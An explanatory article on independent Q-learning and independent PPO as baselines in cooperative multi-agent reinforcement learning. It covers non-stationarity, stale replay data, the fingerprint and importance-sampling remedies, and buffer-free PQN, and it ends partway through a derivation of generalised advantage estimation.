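# Independent PPO and Independent Q-Learning as Baselines in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

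## What does it mean for a team of agents to learn independently?

Independent learning is the simplest way to train a team of agents with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm. It learns from its own observations and actions and the reward, and treats the other agents as part of the environment.

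Two versions built on neural networks are standard in research on cooperative teams. In independent Q-learning (IQL), each agent learns how valuable its own actions are. In independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), each agent adjusts its behaviour directly with PPO, a popular single-agent algorithm that limits how much behaviour changes in one update. Researchers use both mainly as baselines that a new algorithm has to beat, so it matters why they fail. If IQL loses a comparison because someone chose its settings badly, but the designers of the winning method credit their coordination mechanism, readers are misled about why that method won.

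### The team problem

The usual model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. For example, two warehouse robots, A and B, must lift a heavy crate together. The full state $s$ consists of the positions of both robots and the crate. At each step, both robots simultaneously choose an action (move one cell, wait, or lift), and the two actions form the joint action. A transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the joint action. Each robot then receives its own observation, such as the few cells in front of its camera, and the team receives a single reward of 10 if both robots lift the crate at the same moment and −1 otherwise. Because the reward is shared, a robot that lifts from the right place at the right time still receives −1 if its partner is elsewhere.

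Neither robot observes the state, so each has to rely on memory. Robot A's local history $h_A$ is the sequence of actions it has taken and observations it has received. Its local policy $\pi_A$ maps that history to an action, or to a probability for each action. The joint policy is the pair of local policies, and because each robot draws its action separately, the probabilities multiply:

$$\pi(a_A, a_B \mid h_A, h_B) = \pi_A(a_A \mid h_A)\,\pi_B(a_B \mid h_B)$$

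The goal is to find the joint policy with the highest expected value of $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

If A spotted the crate behind a shelf two steps ago, B can't act on that sighting unless B saw it too. This restriction makes the problem very hard. According to Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a single agent that sees the whole state can find an optimal policy over a finite number of steps in polynomial time, even in the worst case. In the worst case, a single agent with a partial view needs essentially exponential time, and a team with separate partial views needs essentially doubly exponential time (the problem is NEXP-complete). Practical methods therefore approximate the solution. Much of the older research also lets every agent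 see the full state, which turns the Dec-POMDP into a fully cooperative Markov game.

### Q-values, policy gradients and critics

A Q-value, written $Q(s,a)$, is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows a given policy from then on. Q-learning estimates these values for the best policy. After each step, which yields a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$, the agent moves its old estimate a little towards a new one:

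$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)\right)$$

Here $b$ ranges over the actions available in the next state. Suppose the old estimate is 4, the reward is −1, the best value in the next state is 8, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1. The update target is $-1 + 0.9 \times 8 = 6.2$, so the estimate rises from 4 to 4.22. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest Q-value but sometimes tries another to explore. Under partial observability, the history $h$ replaces the state $s$.

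Policy gradient methods represent the policy directly as a function with adjustable parameters $\psi$, typically the weights of a neural network, instead of deriving it from value estimates. The agent acts, adds up the discounted rewards that followed an action to get the return $G$, and shifts the parameters in the direction $G\,\nabla_\psi \log \pi(a \mid h)$. Actions that preceded high returns become more probable. These updates are noisy because $G$ depends on everything that happened afterwards, including much that was unrelated to the action.

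A critic reduces this noise. It is a second learned function, $V(h)$, that estimates how much reward to expect from the current history $h$ onwards. The policy, called the actor, learns from the difference $r + \gamma V(h') - V(h)$, where $h'$ is the history one step later. This difference is positive when a step went better than the critic predicted and negative when it went worse. PPO is an actor-critic method, so each IPPO agent has its own policy and critic.

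These methods also differ in which data they can use. PPO is on-policy, meaning that it learns from experience its current policy has just generated, then discards it. Q-learning can also learn from experience that other policies generated, including earlier versions of the agent's own, which makes it off-policy. It can do this because its update uses the next action with the highest estimated value, even if the agent took a different one. Deep versions of Q-learning store past experience in a replay buffer and draw training samples from it. In a team, this experience can become outdated because it also reflects how the teammates used to behave.

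### What each agent may know

Training schemes for teams fall into three groups, according to how much the agents pool.

| Scheme | Information used in training | Information used in execution |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | The agent's own observations and actions, and the shared reward | The agent's own history |
| Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) | Observations and actions of all agents, often the true state as well | The agent's own history |
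| Fully centralised | Observations and actions of all agents | The histories of all agents |

The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) classes the top and bottom rows of the table as reductions to single-agent learning. Full centralisation treats the team as one agent that chooses joint actions, while independent learning treats each member as a separate agent in a shared environment. CTDE, the most common scheme, takes advantage of the fact that most training happens in a simulator, where global information is readily available. Some CTDE methods use a centralised critic, which uses global information during training and isn't needed afterwards; MAPPO is the version of IPPO with such a critic. Others use value decomposition, which builds a team value out of per-agent values. The distinction between independent learning and CTDE is less clear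 in practice than in the table, because many "independent" implementations share one set of network weights among all agents, which Amato counts as a form of CTDE.

One argument for independent learning is that it scales better with the number of agents. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, consider a team of seven agents with six actions each. Independent Q-learners need $7 \times 6 = 42$ values per state, while a learner that values joint actions needs $6^7 = 279{,}936$. An eighth agent raises the first number to 48 and the second to almost 1.7 million. Neural networks do not store tables, but the size of a network with one output per joint action would also grow exponentially with the number of agents. Independent learning is also the only option for robots that must learn in the field with no simulator and no channel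 to a central trainer.

### Why the environment seems to move

What the agents give up is a fixed environment. Take the fully observable case and write $a_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone except agent $i$. The true transition function $T(s, a_i, a_{-i}, s')$ never changes. Agent $i$, however, controls only $a_i$ and keeps no record of $a_{-i}$. Its teammates draw their actions from their policies $\pi_j$, so the transition probability that agent $i$ experiences is the true one averaged over what they might do:

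$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \left[\prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)\right] T(s, a_i, a_{-i}, s')$$

The weights in square brackets are the teammates' policies. As the teammates learn, these weights change, so $P_i$ changes even though $T$ stays the same. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

Suppose the crate rises with probability 0.9 if both robots lift and never rises if only one does. Early in training, B lifts in 20% of the steps in which both stand at the crate, so for A, lifting works with probability $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. Once B has learned to lift 80% of the time, the same action in the same state works with probability 0.72. What A learned from its early attempts is now out of date. When A adapts, B's apparent environment changes too.

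Exploration adds to the disturbance. Matignon and colleagues point out that if each of $n$ agents explores with probability $\varepsilon$, at least one explores with probability $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n$. With seven agents that each explore 10% of the time, at least one explores on about 52% of steps. When a familiar action goes wrong, an agent cannot tell whether a teammate has changed its policy, a teammate was exploring, or the environment is random.

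The difficulty in independent learning comes from all the agents learning at once, not from ignoring teammates in itself. If the teammates' policies are fixed, $P_i$ is fixed too, and agent $i$ faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Amato makes the same point for Dec-POMDPs, where the hidden part of agent $i$'s problem includes its teammates' histories as well as the state.

Non-stationarity is a greater problem for Q-learning than for policy gradients. The proof that Q-learning converges assumes a stationary environment, and Amato describes it as an open question which assumptions would make independent Q-learners converge, and to what. With policy gradients, the joint policy is a product of the agents' policies, so its logarithm is a sum in which only one term contains agent $i$'s parameters. If the agents share a reward, the gradient agent $i$ computes alone is therefore exactly its portion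 of the gradient for the whole team. Amato credits this result to Peshkin and colleagues, who showed in 2000 that simple independent policy gradients reach a local optimum, provided that all agents update at the same time on the same stretch of experience. That optimum may be poor, but the result makes non-stationarity alone a weak explanation when an on-policy independent method fails.

### Tan's hunters

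The experimental comparison of independent and cooperative learning goes back to Tan (1993), *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Tan placed hunters and randomly moving prey on a grid. A hunter could move up, down, left or right, and it perceived only the relative position of the nearest prey within a limited visual field. A capture earned a reward, and every other move incurred a small penalty. The hunters used tabular Q-learning, and the main measure was the average number of steps to a capture. Independent hunters easily beat hunters that moved at random. Tan wanted to know whether cooperation would improve on that, and what its drawbacks would be.

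In one kind of cooperation, shared sensation, two hunters told each other what they saw, though either could catch the prey alone. With the widest of the three visual fields Tan tried, these mutual scouts were faster than independent hunters both during training and in the final test. With the narrowest, they were slower during training and no better in the test. Tan's explanation is that a short-sighted scout could not stay with the prey long enough for its partner to learn to catch up. The scouts' reports then increased the number of situations each hunter had to learn about without helping it much.

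Tan also let hunters share what they had learned. Some pairs used a single common policy, some averaged their policies at intervals, and some replayed each other's successful hunts. All three methods sped up early training, but the independent hunters eventually performed just as well.

Independent hunters did clearly worse on joint tasks, in which a capture required two hunters in the prey's cell or next to it. With two prey on the grid, each independent hunter learned to head straight for a prey. Sometimes both picked the same one and succeeded, but often they split up and were penalised, and their performance kept fluctuating. Tan then added the partner's relative position to each hunter's input. These hunters learned more slowly at first because they had far more situations to tell apart, but they soon overtook the independent ones and finished well ahead. Hunters that also exchanged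 sightings started slower still and finished best. The advantage over independent hunters persisted with a single prey, when they could not choose different targets. Tan attributed this to better "herding" patterns, but conceded that the patterns were difficult to analyse.

The paper's terminology differs from today's, which affects how to interpret this last experiment. The hunters that merely observed their partner still learned values only for their own actions, each from its own experience, so by the current definition they were independent learners with better observations. Tan's strongest evidence against independence is therefore mostly about what agents can see rather than how they learn.

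### Independent learners and joint-action learners

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, drew the line elsewhere, at whether an agent takes its partners' actions into account. An independent learner records its own action and the reward, and estimates $Q(a_i)$. A joint-action learner also observes, after the fact, what the others did, and estimates a value for every joint action. It still cannot choose for them. So it counts how often each partner has played each action, treats those frequencies $\hat{p}_j$ as the partner's strategy, and rates its own options by the expected value

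$$EV(a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} Q(a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \hat{p}_j(a_j)$$

Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners with joint-action learners in a game where two agents each choose between two actions. Two of the four combinations give both agents 10, and the other two give them 0. Against a partner that picks at random, an independent learner values both of its actions at 5. Once the agents start to favour whichever action currently looks better, a chance difference is enough to lead them to one of the two good combinations. Averaged over 100 trials, independent learners coordinated quickly, settling on each good combination about half the time. Joint-action learners did only somewhat better.

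The extra information helps surprisingly little, and the formula shows why. To choose an action, the joint-action learner averages its detailed table over its partner's likely behaviour, which gives roughly the value that the independent learner estimated directly. This is the same averaging as in the non-stationarity formula, except that the learner does it explicitly. The structure of the game did matter. When mismatched actions bring penalties, as in the paper's "climbing game", either kind of learner can settle on an inferior joint action.

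Atif, Atif, Hajji and colleagues (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate, and When Can a Tabular Study Tell?*, tested the question again on a hunting task like Tan's, with two predators, two prey and 200,000 training episodes. Their central Q-learners kept one table per team over all 25 joint actions, and each agent chose its action by averaging the table's values over its partner's five options. These agents did worse than independent ones as both predators and prey, on 5×5 and 8×8 grids, and the predators coordinated no more than independent ones did. When both predators acted on the best joint action in the table, capture time fell by 42% in one setting, the small grid with prey faster than the predators and no limit on stamina. This change didn't help in any setting on the larger grid, where the agents had reached only about half of the 11.3 million possible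 states, most of them once or twice, and so had usually never tried the best joint action.

Joint actions are therefore harder to learn mainly because they require more experience, since a Q-table can contain an entry for the right joint action before the agents have learned its value. However, the task used by Atif and colleagues favoured independent learners because a single predator could capture prey alone, whereas Tan's independent hunters failed when teamwork was compulsory. The independent agents in Atif and colleagues' study also learned from individual rewards rather than the single team reward of a Dec-POMDP, although the study included a shared-reward variant to separate that effect.

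### Independent PPO in current work

IPPO is still used as a baseline in 2026. *CoRe-MARL* (2026) compares it with MAPPO on a redistribution problem, in which agents try to raise service across a network of centres and keep it evenly spread. Both methods improved over 30,000 training episodes. Over the last 100 episodes, the mean reward was −5.68 for MAPPO and −17.81 for IPPO, so MAPPO's penalty was 68% smaller. The gap in service was smaller in relative terms. At the final checkpoint, MAPPO delivered 11.4% more service across the network and 31% more at the worst-served centre. This comparison is attractive because, in principle, the two algorithms differ only in the critic's input.

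Other researchers choose IPPO as the training method itself. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (Lejmi, 2026) splits an automated trader into two agents, one that quotes prices and one that manages the risk of the resulting position. Lejmi trains them independently on recorded data from the prediction market Polymarket. The split on its own performed poorly. Results improved substantially after Lejmi redesigned the rewards, mixing some of the pair's total profit into each agent's own share and charging the quoting agent for the price movement that followed each of its trades. Lejmi trained each configuration only once, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

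## How does deep independent Q-learning work, and why does its replay buffer cause trouble?

Tan's hunters perceived so little that their Q-values fitted in a table. A table doesn't work well when the input is a screen image or a long history, because an agent rarely meets exactly the same input twice. Deep IQL gives each agent a neural network instead. The rest of its design comes from the deep Q-network (DQN), the algorithm Google DeepMind used to train single agents to play Atari video games. One part of that design, the replay buffer, relies on old experience still describing the environment, but that experience is often out of date when the teammates are learning too.

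### The algorithm step by step

Agent $i$ has a network $Q_i(h, a; \theta_i)$ that takes the local history $h$ and outputs a value for each action $a$. The symbol $\theta_i$ stands for the network's weights. Histories grow with every step, so the network is usually recurrent: it reads one observation at a time and carries forward a summary of the past, called the hidden state. Each agent also has a replay buffer $D_i$ and a target network, which is an older copy of its Q-network with weights $\theta_i^-$. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lays out the procedure as a loop that runs at every time step:

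1. The agent adds its newest observation to its history $h$.
2. With probability $\varepsilon$ it picks a random action. Otherwise it picks the action with the highest Q-value. This rule is called $\varepsilon$-greedy.
3. All agents act at once. Agent $i$ receives the reward $r$ and a new observation, which extends its history to $h'$.
4. The agent stores the transition $(h, a, r, h')$ in $D_i$. The record does not include what the teammates did.
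5. The agent draws a random batch of $B$ stored transitions and computes a target for each one, $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(h', a'; \theta_i^-)$, or just $y = r$ if the episode ended there.
6. It adjusts $\theta_i$ by gradient descent to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{B} \left(y_k - Q_i(h_k, a_k; \theta_i)\right)^2$$

At regular intervals the agent copies $\theta_i$ into $\theta_i^-$. Between copies the target network stays frozen.

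*A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains IQL for two million time steps on a small task in which three agents must spread out over three landmarks. Learning starts after the first 10,000 steps. The buffer size is 5,000, each batch contains 32 samples, the hidden layers have 64 units, and $\varepsilon$ falls from 0.8 to 0.02.

Here is one update in numbers, for robot A from the crate example. Suppose its network has summarised the current history as the pair $(1, 2)$ and computes the value of lifting as a weighted sum of the two, with weights 1 and 0.5. The value is $1 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$. The stored reward is −1, the target network's best value for the next history is 5, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The target is therefore $-1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 3.5$, the error is 1.5 and the squared loss is 2.25. The gradient of the loss with respect to the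 two weights is $-2 \times 1.5 \times (1, 2) = (-3, -6)$. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weights move to 1.15 and 0.8, and the value of lifting rises to $1.15 + 1.6 = 2.75$. (A real update would also change the layers that produced the summary.)

In a table, this update would have changed only one entry, but in the network it also changes the value of lifting for other histories. For a history that the network summarises as $(2, 1)$, that value rises from 2.5 to 3.1, although the robot has learned nothing new about that situation. This spillover lets a network generalise, but it also makes training fragile. Consecutive steps look alike, so a network that trains on them in order will fit what the agent is currently doing and spoil its estimates for everything else.

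Replay reduces this problem by mixing situations from many different times in each batch. It also lets the agent use each experience repeatedly. The target network addresses a related problem, since without it every update would move the target as well as the estimate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes replay as a "decorrelation and data-reuse mechanism" and warns that it doesn't make the samples truly independent, since a changing policy produced them.

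### Two paddles in Pong

Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the tables in IQL with deep networks, changing little more than the game's interface. They used the video game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and gave each paddle its own DQN with DeepMind's published architecture and parameters. Both networks received the raw screen image and chose between moving up, moving down, standing still and launching the ball. Training lasted 50 epochs of 250,000 time steps. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 5% over a million steps and stayed there.

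The experiment varied only the reward. A player who let the ball past always received −1, while the other player received $\rho$, which ranged from 1 (ordinary competitive Pong) to −1 (full cooperation, where both players lose a point whenever the ball goes out). After training, each pair played ten games.

| Reward for getting the ball past the other player ($\rho$) | Paddle bounces per point | Wall bounces per paddle bounce | Frames until the serve |
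|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (competitive) | 7.15 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0 | 4.31 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 (cooperative) | 654.66 | 0.01 | 393 |

The cooperative pair kept the ball in play about 90 times longer than the competitive pair. In the best rallies, both paddles moved to the top edge of the screen and hit the ball horizontally to each other. The edge is a good position because a random action can push a paddle away from it in only one direction, and the paddle then moves straight back. The agents found this arrangement only in some rallies, so the cooperative average has a standard deviation of 543. They also learned not to serve, because no positive reward was available and starting a rally could only lose them points. Instead, they waited until a random action launched the ball.

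Two independent DQNs could thus learn a coordinated strategy from pixels, even with replay buffers. Pong is an easy test, though, because each agent sees the whole screen, including the other paddle, and has only one teammate to track. Tampuu and colleagues also didn't train a joint learner for comparison. The value estimates were too high as well. In the competitive game, two equally good players should each expect about zero, but both networks predicted around 0.5 in most situations. Tampuu and colleagues attributed this to Q-learning's known tendency to overestimate, which comes from taking the maximum over noisy estimates.

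A later comparison, *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021), reached a similar conclusion about competitive Pong. Independent DQN finished close behind the winner, DRON, a Q-learning method that models the opponent. The study notes that the joint observation adds nothing when both players already see everything. It also cautions that its agents shared one set of weights, so the network had been trained on both sides of the game.

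### How stored data go stale

Single-agent Q-learning can reuse old experience because a transition records how the environment responded to an action, and this remains valid when the agent's policy changes. In a team, the outcome also depended on the teammates' actions, and the stored transition does not show whether they would still act the same way. Q-learning can learn from off-policy data, but this accounts only for changes in the agent's own behaviour.

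Suppose two agents each choose between actions A and B, and the team receives 10 if both choose A and 0 otherwise. While the first agent was filling its buffer, its teammate chose A with probability 0.2, so the stored samples of A have an average reward of 2. The teammate now chooses A with probability 0.9, so A has an expected reward of 9. If the agent trains on an even mix of old and new samples, the value of A that minimises the squared loss is 5.5, the average of 2 and 9. If the agent also had a third action with a guaranteed reward of 7, it would prefer that action to A, even though A is better with its current teammate.

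An agent without a buffer also needs time to catch up, but its error shrinks as it collects new samples. With a learning rate of 0.1, a tabular estimate that starts at 2 reaches about 6.6 on average after ten fresh samples of A and 8.1 after twenty. With the buffer, the estimate moves towards 5.5 for as long as half the samples are old, however many updates the agent makes.

Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) proposed two remedies based on this argument in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They noted that the many successes of independent Q-learners that Matignon and colleagues had collected did not involve deep learning and so did not depend on replay. Earlier researchers who combined IQL with deep networks had kept their buffers short or switched replay off, which made learning somewhat less sample-efficient and less stable.

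### Reweighting old samples

The first remedy is importance sampling, a standard statistical method for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another. When an agent stores a transition, it also stores the probability with which its teammates chose their actions. When it replays the transition, it multiplies the squared error by

$$w = \frac{\pi_{-i}^{\text{now}}(a_{-i} \mid s)}{\pi_{-i}^{\text{then}}(a_{-i} \mid s)}$$

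where $\pi_{-i}$ is the product of the teammates' policies and $a_{-i}$ their actions. Samples of teammate behaviour that has become more common count for more, and samples of behaviour the teammates have abandoned count for less.

In the example, an old sample in which the teammate chose A gets the weight $0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5$. One in which it chose B gets $0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125$. The weighted average of the old data is

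$$0.2 \times 4.5 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 0.125 \times 0 = 9$$

which is the correct present value, recovered entirely from stale samples.

The correction adds noise. Out of 100 old samples, the 20 in which the teammate chose A carry 90% of the total weight. The usual formula, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, gives an effective sample size of only about 25. More teammates increase the noise because their ratios multiply. If four teammates had all changed in this way, the weights would range from about 0.0002 to 410.

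To reduce the noise, Foerster and colleagues clipped the weights to between 0.01 and 2, raised them to the power $1/(n-1)$ for a team of $n$ agents, and divided them by their running average. These steps introduce bias. In the two-agent example, the exponent is 1, so it has no effect, but clipping 4.5 to 2 lowers the estimate from 9 to 8.

The method is also exact only if the agents see the full state. Under partial observability, the teammates' policies also affect which hidden states are likely given an agent's own history, and Foerster and colleagues knew of no tractable way to correct for that. The method also requires every agent to know how likely its teammates' actions were, both when they were taken and under the teammates' current policies. A simulator can easily provide these probabilities, but an independent learner, strictly defined, doesn't have access to them.

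### Dating old samples

Because the value of an action changes over time, the second remedy gives the network an extra input that indicates which period a sample comes from. It builds on hyper Q-learning, proposed by Tesauro in 2003, in which each agent's input includes an estimate of the other agents' policies. The Q-function then no longer has to change when those policies do. This is impractical when each policy is a deep network, because the input would have to contain all of the network's weights.

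Foerster and colleagues observed that an agent only needs to tell apart the teammate policies that generated the data in its buffer. Those policies lie along a single path from the start of training to the present, so a label marking the position on that path is enough. Their label, called a "fingerprint", consists of the training iteration $e$ and the exploration rate $\varepsilon$, which they append to the agent's observation. In the example, the network could then value A at 2 for early fingerprints and at 9 for recent ones, instead of 5.5 for both. If all agents follow the same exploration schedule, the fingerprint requires no information from the teammates.

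Late in training, once the policies have settled, the iteration number in the fingerprint keeps rising although nothing else changes. The network then has to learn that many different fingerprints go with the same value, which makes the value function harder to fit and to generalise from.

### The StarCraft experiments

Foerster and colleagues tested both remedies in *StarCraft*, a strategy game, on battles of three marines against three and five against five. One agent controlled each marine on the team, and the game's built-in AI, set to attack constantly, controlled the enemies. Each agent saw only the part of the map around its own marine. For each unit in view, it received the distance, relative position, health and weapon cooldown. It could move in a direction, attack a chosen enemy, stop or do nothing. The reward at each step was the damage done to the enemy, with the team's remaining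 health added at the end. To win, the marines had to position themselves well and concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time.

Training lasted 2,500 episodes, and $\varepsilon$ fell from 1.0 to 0.02 over the first 1,500. The researchers ran every variant with two types of network. The feed-forward network received only the current observation, while the recurrent one processed whole episodes, so it could use the history.

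With feed-forward networks, the fingerprint improved performance greatly over plain replay. Importance sampling helped only slightly, and combining the two was no better than using the fingerprint alone. Importance sampling became less effective as exploration faded because the teammates' policies became almost deterministic. Most of the weights then dropped to about $\varepsilon$ or less, so only a few samples still had much influence on learning. Foerster and colleagues expected importance sampling to do better in tasks where $\varepsilon$ can stay higher.

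The gains were smaller with recurrent networks. Neither remedy helped in the three-marine battles. In the five-marine battles, the fingerprint clearly improved performance, but importance sampling did not help. The likely reason is that a recurrent network can often infer a sample's age without help. If the marines in a replayed episode move randomly, for example, the episode must come from early in training. The researchers tested this explanation by training a linear model to predict $\varepsilon$ from the network's hidden state halfway through an episode. The model predicted $\varepsilon$ reasonably well even for a network that had never received a fingerprint, and better for one that had. Since recurrent networks are the usual choice under partial observability, stale data may do less damage in a typical IQL implementation than the two-action example suggests.

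The most surprising result is that agents trained without replay did worse in every setting than agents with an uncorrected buffer, even though they had no stale data. Foerster and colleagues had argued that an independent learner can track its teammates without a buffer, but that a buffer full of obsolete experience makes this seem hopeless. They attributed the poor results without replay to a lack of variety. Once $\varepsilon$ was small, each new episode resembled the last, and the network overfitted to its current behaviour. When a rare exploratory action took an agent to an unusual state, it relied on values that had not been updated for many iterations, or that updates elsewhere had distorted.

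The replay buffer gives IQL the varied data its networks need, but it also supplies old data that mislead them about their teammates. A method that got varied data from another source could do without the old data.

### Smaller buffers, then none

Many researchers have kept the buffer. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) notes that IQL is still a frequent baseline for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The paper's version of IQL builds on R2D2, a recurrent form of DQN with replay, and plays well with the partners it trained with. Other researchers shrink the buffer so that old samples leave it sooner. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Design in Photonic Integrated Circuits* (2025) recommends this for its IQL baseline, and adds that even recent samples introduce bias because they include teammates' random exploratory actions,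 which aren't part of their final policies.

Hardware created the pressure to abandon the replay buffer altogether. In *JaxMARL*, Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023) rewrote popular multi-agent environments so that simulation and learning both run on a graphics processor (GPU), with thousands of copies of an environment in parallel. PPO suited this set-up well, but Q-learning did not, because its replay buffer has to share the GPU's limited memory. For this reason, Rutherford and colleagues left Q-learning out of their Hanabi tests and the largest battles in SMAX, their simplified version of the StarCraft tasks. Where they could run both on SMAX, a PPO run took 10 minutes and a Q-learning run took 60.

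*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows et al., 2024) introduced the parallelised Q-network (PQN) in response, which uses neither a large replay buffer nor a target network. PQN gets varied training data by running many copies of the environment at once. In the SMAX experiments, 128 copies each ran for 128 steps under the current $\varepsilon$-greedy policy, producing 16,384 steps of experience. The algorithm split these steps into 16 batches, went through them four times, then discarded them and collected new ones.

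The targets also differ from those of DQN. Because the data arrive as unbroken stretches of recent play, PQN can use the rewards that actually followed an action and rely less on its own estimate of the next step. It computes the targets backwards from the end of each stretch:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\left[\lambda R_{t+1} + (1-\lambda)\max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')\right]$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the observed rewards receive. With $\lambda = 0$, $R_t$ is the ordinary Q-learning target. If $r_t = -1$, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.5$, the next step's return is 9 and the network's best estimate for the next state is 5, then $R_t = -1 + 0.9 \times (4.5 + 2.5) = 5.3$.

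PQN keeps training stable without a target network by using layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard range. Gallici and colleagues proved that layer normalisation, together with a mild penalty on large weights, makes learning converge if the network is wide enough. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a version of PQN that uses histories instead of states. This version also replaces the buffer and the target network with layer normalisation and fresh experience from parallel environments.

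Gallici and colleagues state the difference in sampling precisely. If $d^{\pi_t}$ is the distribution of situations and actions under the policy at time $t$, a buffer that holds everything up to time $t'$ gives samples from the average of all the past distributions,

$$\frac{1}{t'+1}\sum_{t=0}^{t'} d^{\pi_t}$$

whereas PQN's samples come from approximately $d^{\pi_{t'}}$, the present one. They make this argument for a single agent, but in a team the policies in the formula include those of the teammates. PQN thus removes the old teammate behaviour at its source, without the weights or fingerprints that Foerster and colleagues needed.

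On the multi-agent benchmark SMAX, PQN beat both QMIX and MAPPO, and it learned to coordinate in the hardest battles in about 10 minutes, compared with an hour for QMIX. It also outperformed PPO and a replay-based Q-learning method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In two-player Hanabi, it averaged 24 out of 25 points and needed far less experience than MAPPO. Memory savings ranged from about 10 gigabytes on SMAX to 250 on Hanabi.

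But none of these agents were independent learners. Gallici and colleagues combined PQN with VDN, a form of value decomposition that trains the sum of the agents' values against the team reward. The gains are also hard to credit to fresher data, since PQN differed in normalisation and targets from the replay-based methods it was compared with. Gallici and colleagues tested replay directly by adding a buffer of a million experiences to PQN. Final performance stayed the same, and training took about six times as long. But that test used a single-agent game, with no teammates to make old data misleading. Comparing independent PQN learners with and without a buffer on a team task would show how much stale data harms IQL.

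PQN also depends on simulation. Gallici and colleagues found that it can learn with few parallel environments but clearly benefits from many, and a team of robots learning in the field has only one. Such a team still faces the trade-off between varied and fresh data that Foerster and colleagues found.

### What fresh data can't fix

Parallel simulation, where available, removes the stale data but not the non-stationarity. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that non-stationarity invalidates the convergence guarantees of single-agent algorithms. This includes the proof for PQN, because it assumes a single decision process with fixed dynamics.

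In the two-action example, an agent learning only from fresh samples values A at 2 while its teammate chooses A 20% of the time, and at 9 once the teammate chooses it 90% of the time. Both estimates are accurate when the agent makes them. But if a third action with a guaranteed reward of 7 is available early on, the agent will take it and abandon A. The teammate then has no reason to move towards A either, so the pair may never reach the reward of 10, even without a replay buffer.

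Some evidence from actual training comes from Hanabi, where *A Principle of Targeted Intervention* ran PQN both as independent learners and with VDN. One of the two players then received an additional input and an extra reward for following a convention that human players use, such as always discarding the newest card that nobody has given a hint about. When the players did not share weights, this generally raised the team's score by a significant margin. The paper concludes that the unaided players had probably settled into one of the game's many inferior conventions. Stale data can't be the cause, because they trained without a replay buffer. Independent learning isn't the whole explanation either, because the agents trained with VDN benefited from the same help.

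## How does independent PPO work, and why does clipping matter?

IPPO is on-policy, so it has no replay buffer. It can still train on each batch of fresh experience several times within an iteration, but every update moves the policies further from the ones that produced the data. PPO limits this drift by clipping. In a team, clipping also limits how much an agent's teammates change at once, and some researchers credit clipping for IPPO's unexpectedly good results.

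### Collecting experience and assigning credit

In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) described IPPO and tested it on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles, called maps, in the game *StarCraft II*. Each iteration starts with eight copies of the game running in parallel for 64 or 128 steps. At each step, agent $i$ draws an action from its policy $\pi_i(a \mid h)$ and records its history, the action, the action's probability and the team reward. On most maps, the history $h$ is just the agent's last four observations.

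Next, each agent works out which of its actions turned out better than expected. Its critic $V_i$ sees only the agent's own history, and the one-step error is

$$\delta_{i,t} = r_t + \gamma V_i(h_{i,t+1}) - V_i(h_{i,t})$$

This is the actor-critic difference from the first section, with the team reward as $r_t$. It covers only one step, so an action that pays off ten steps later gets credit only if the critic already anticipates the payoff. An agent could instead add up all the rewards that followed, but that sum is noisy. Generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed for single agents, is a compromise between the two:

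$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \delta_{i,t} + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{i,t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{i,t+2} + \dots$$

The sum runs to the end of the recorded stretch. To see where it comes from, consider an estimate that uses $k$ actual rewards and then relies on the critic:

$$\hat{A}^{(k)}_{i,t} = r_t + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V_i(h_{i,t+k}) - V_i(h_{i,t})$$

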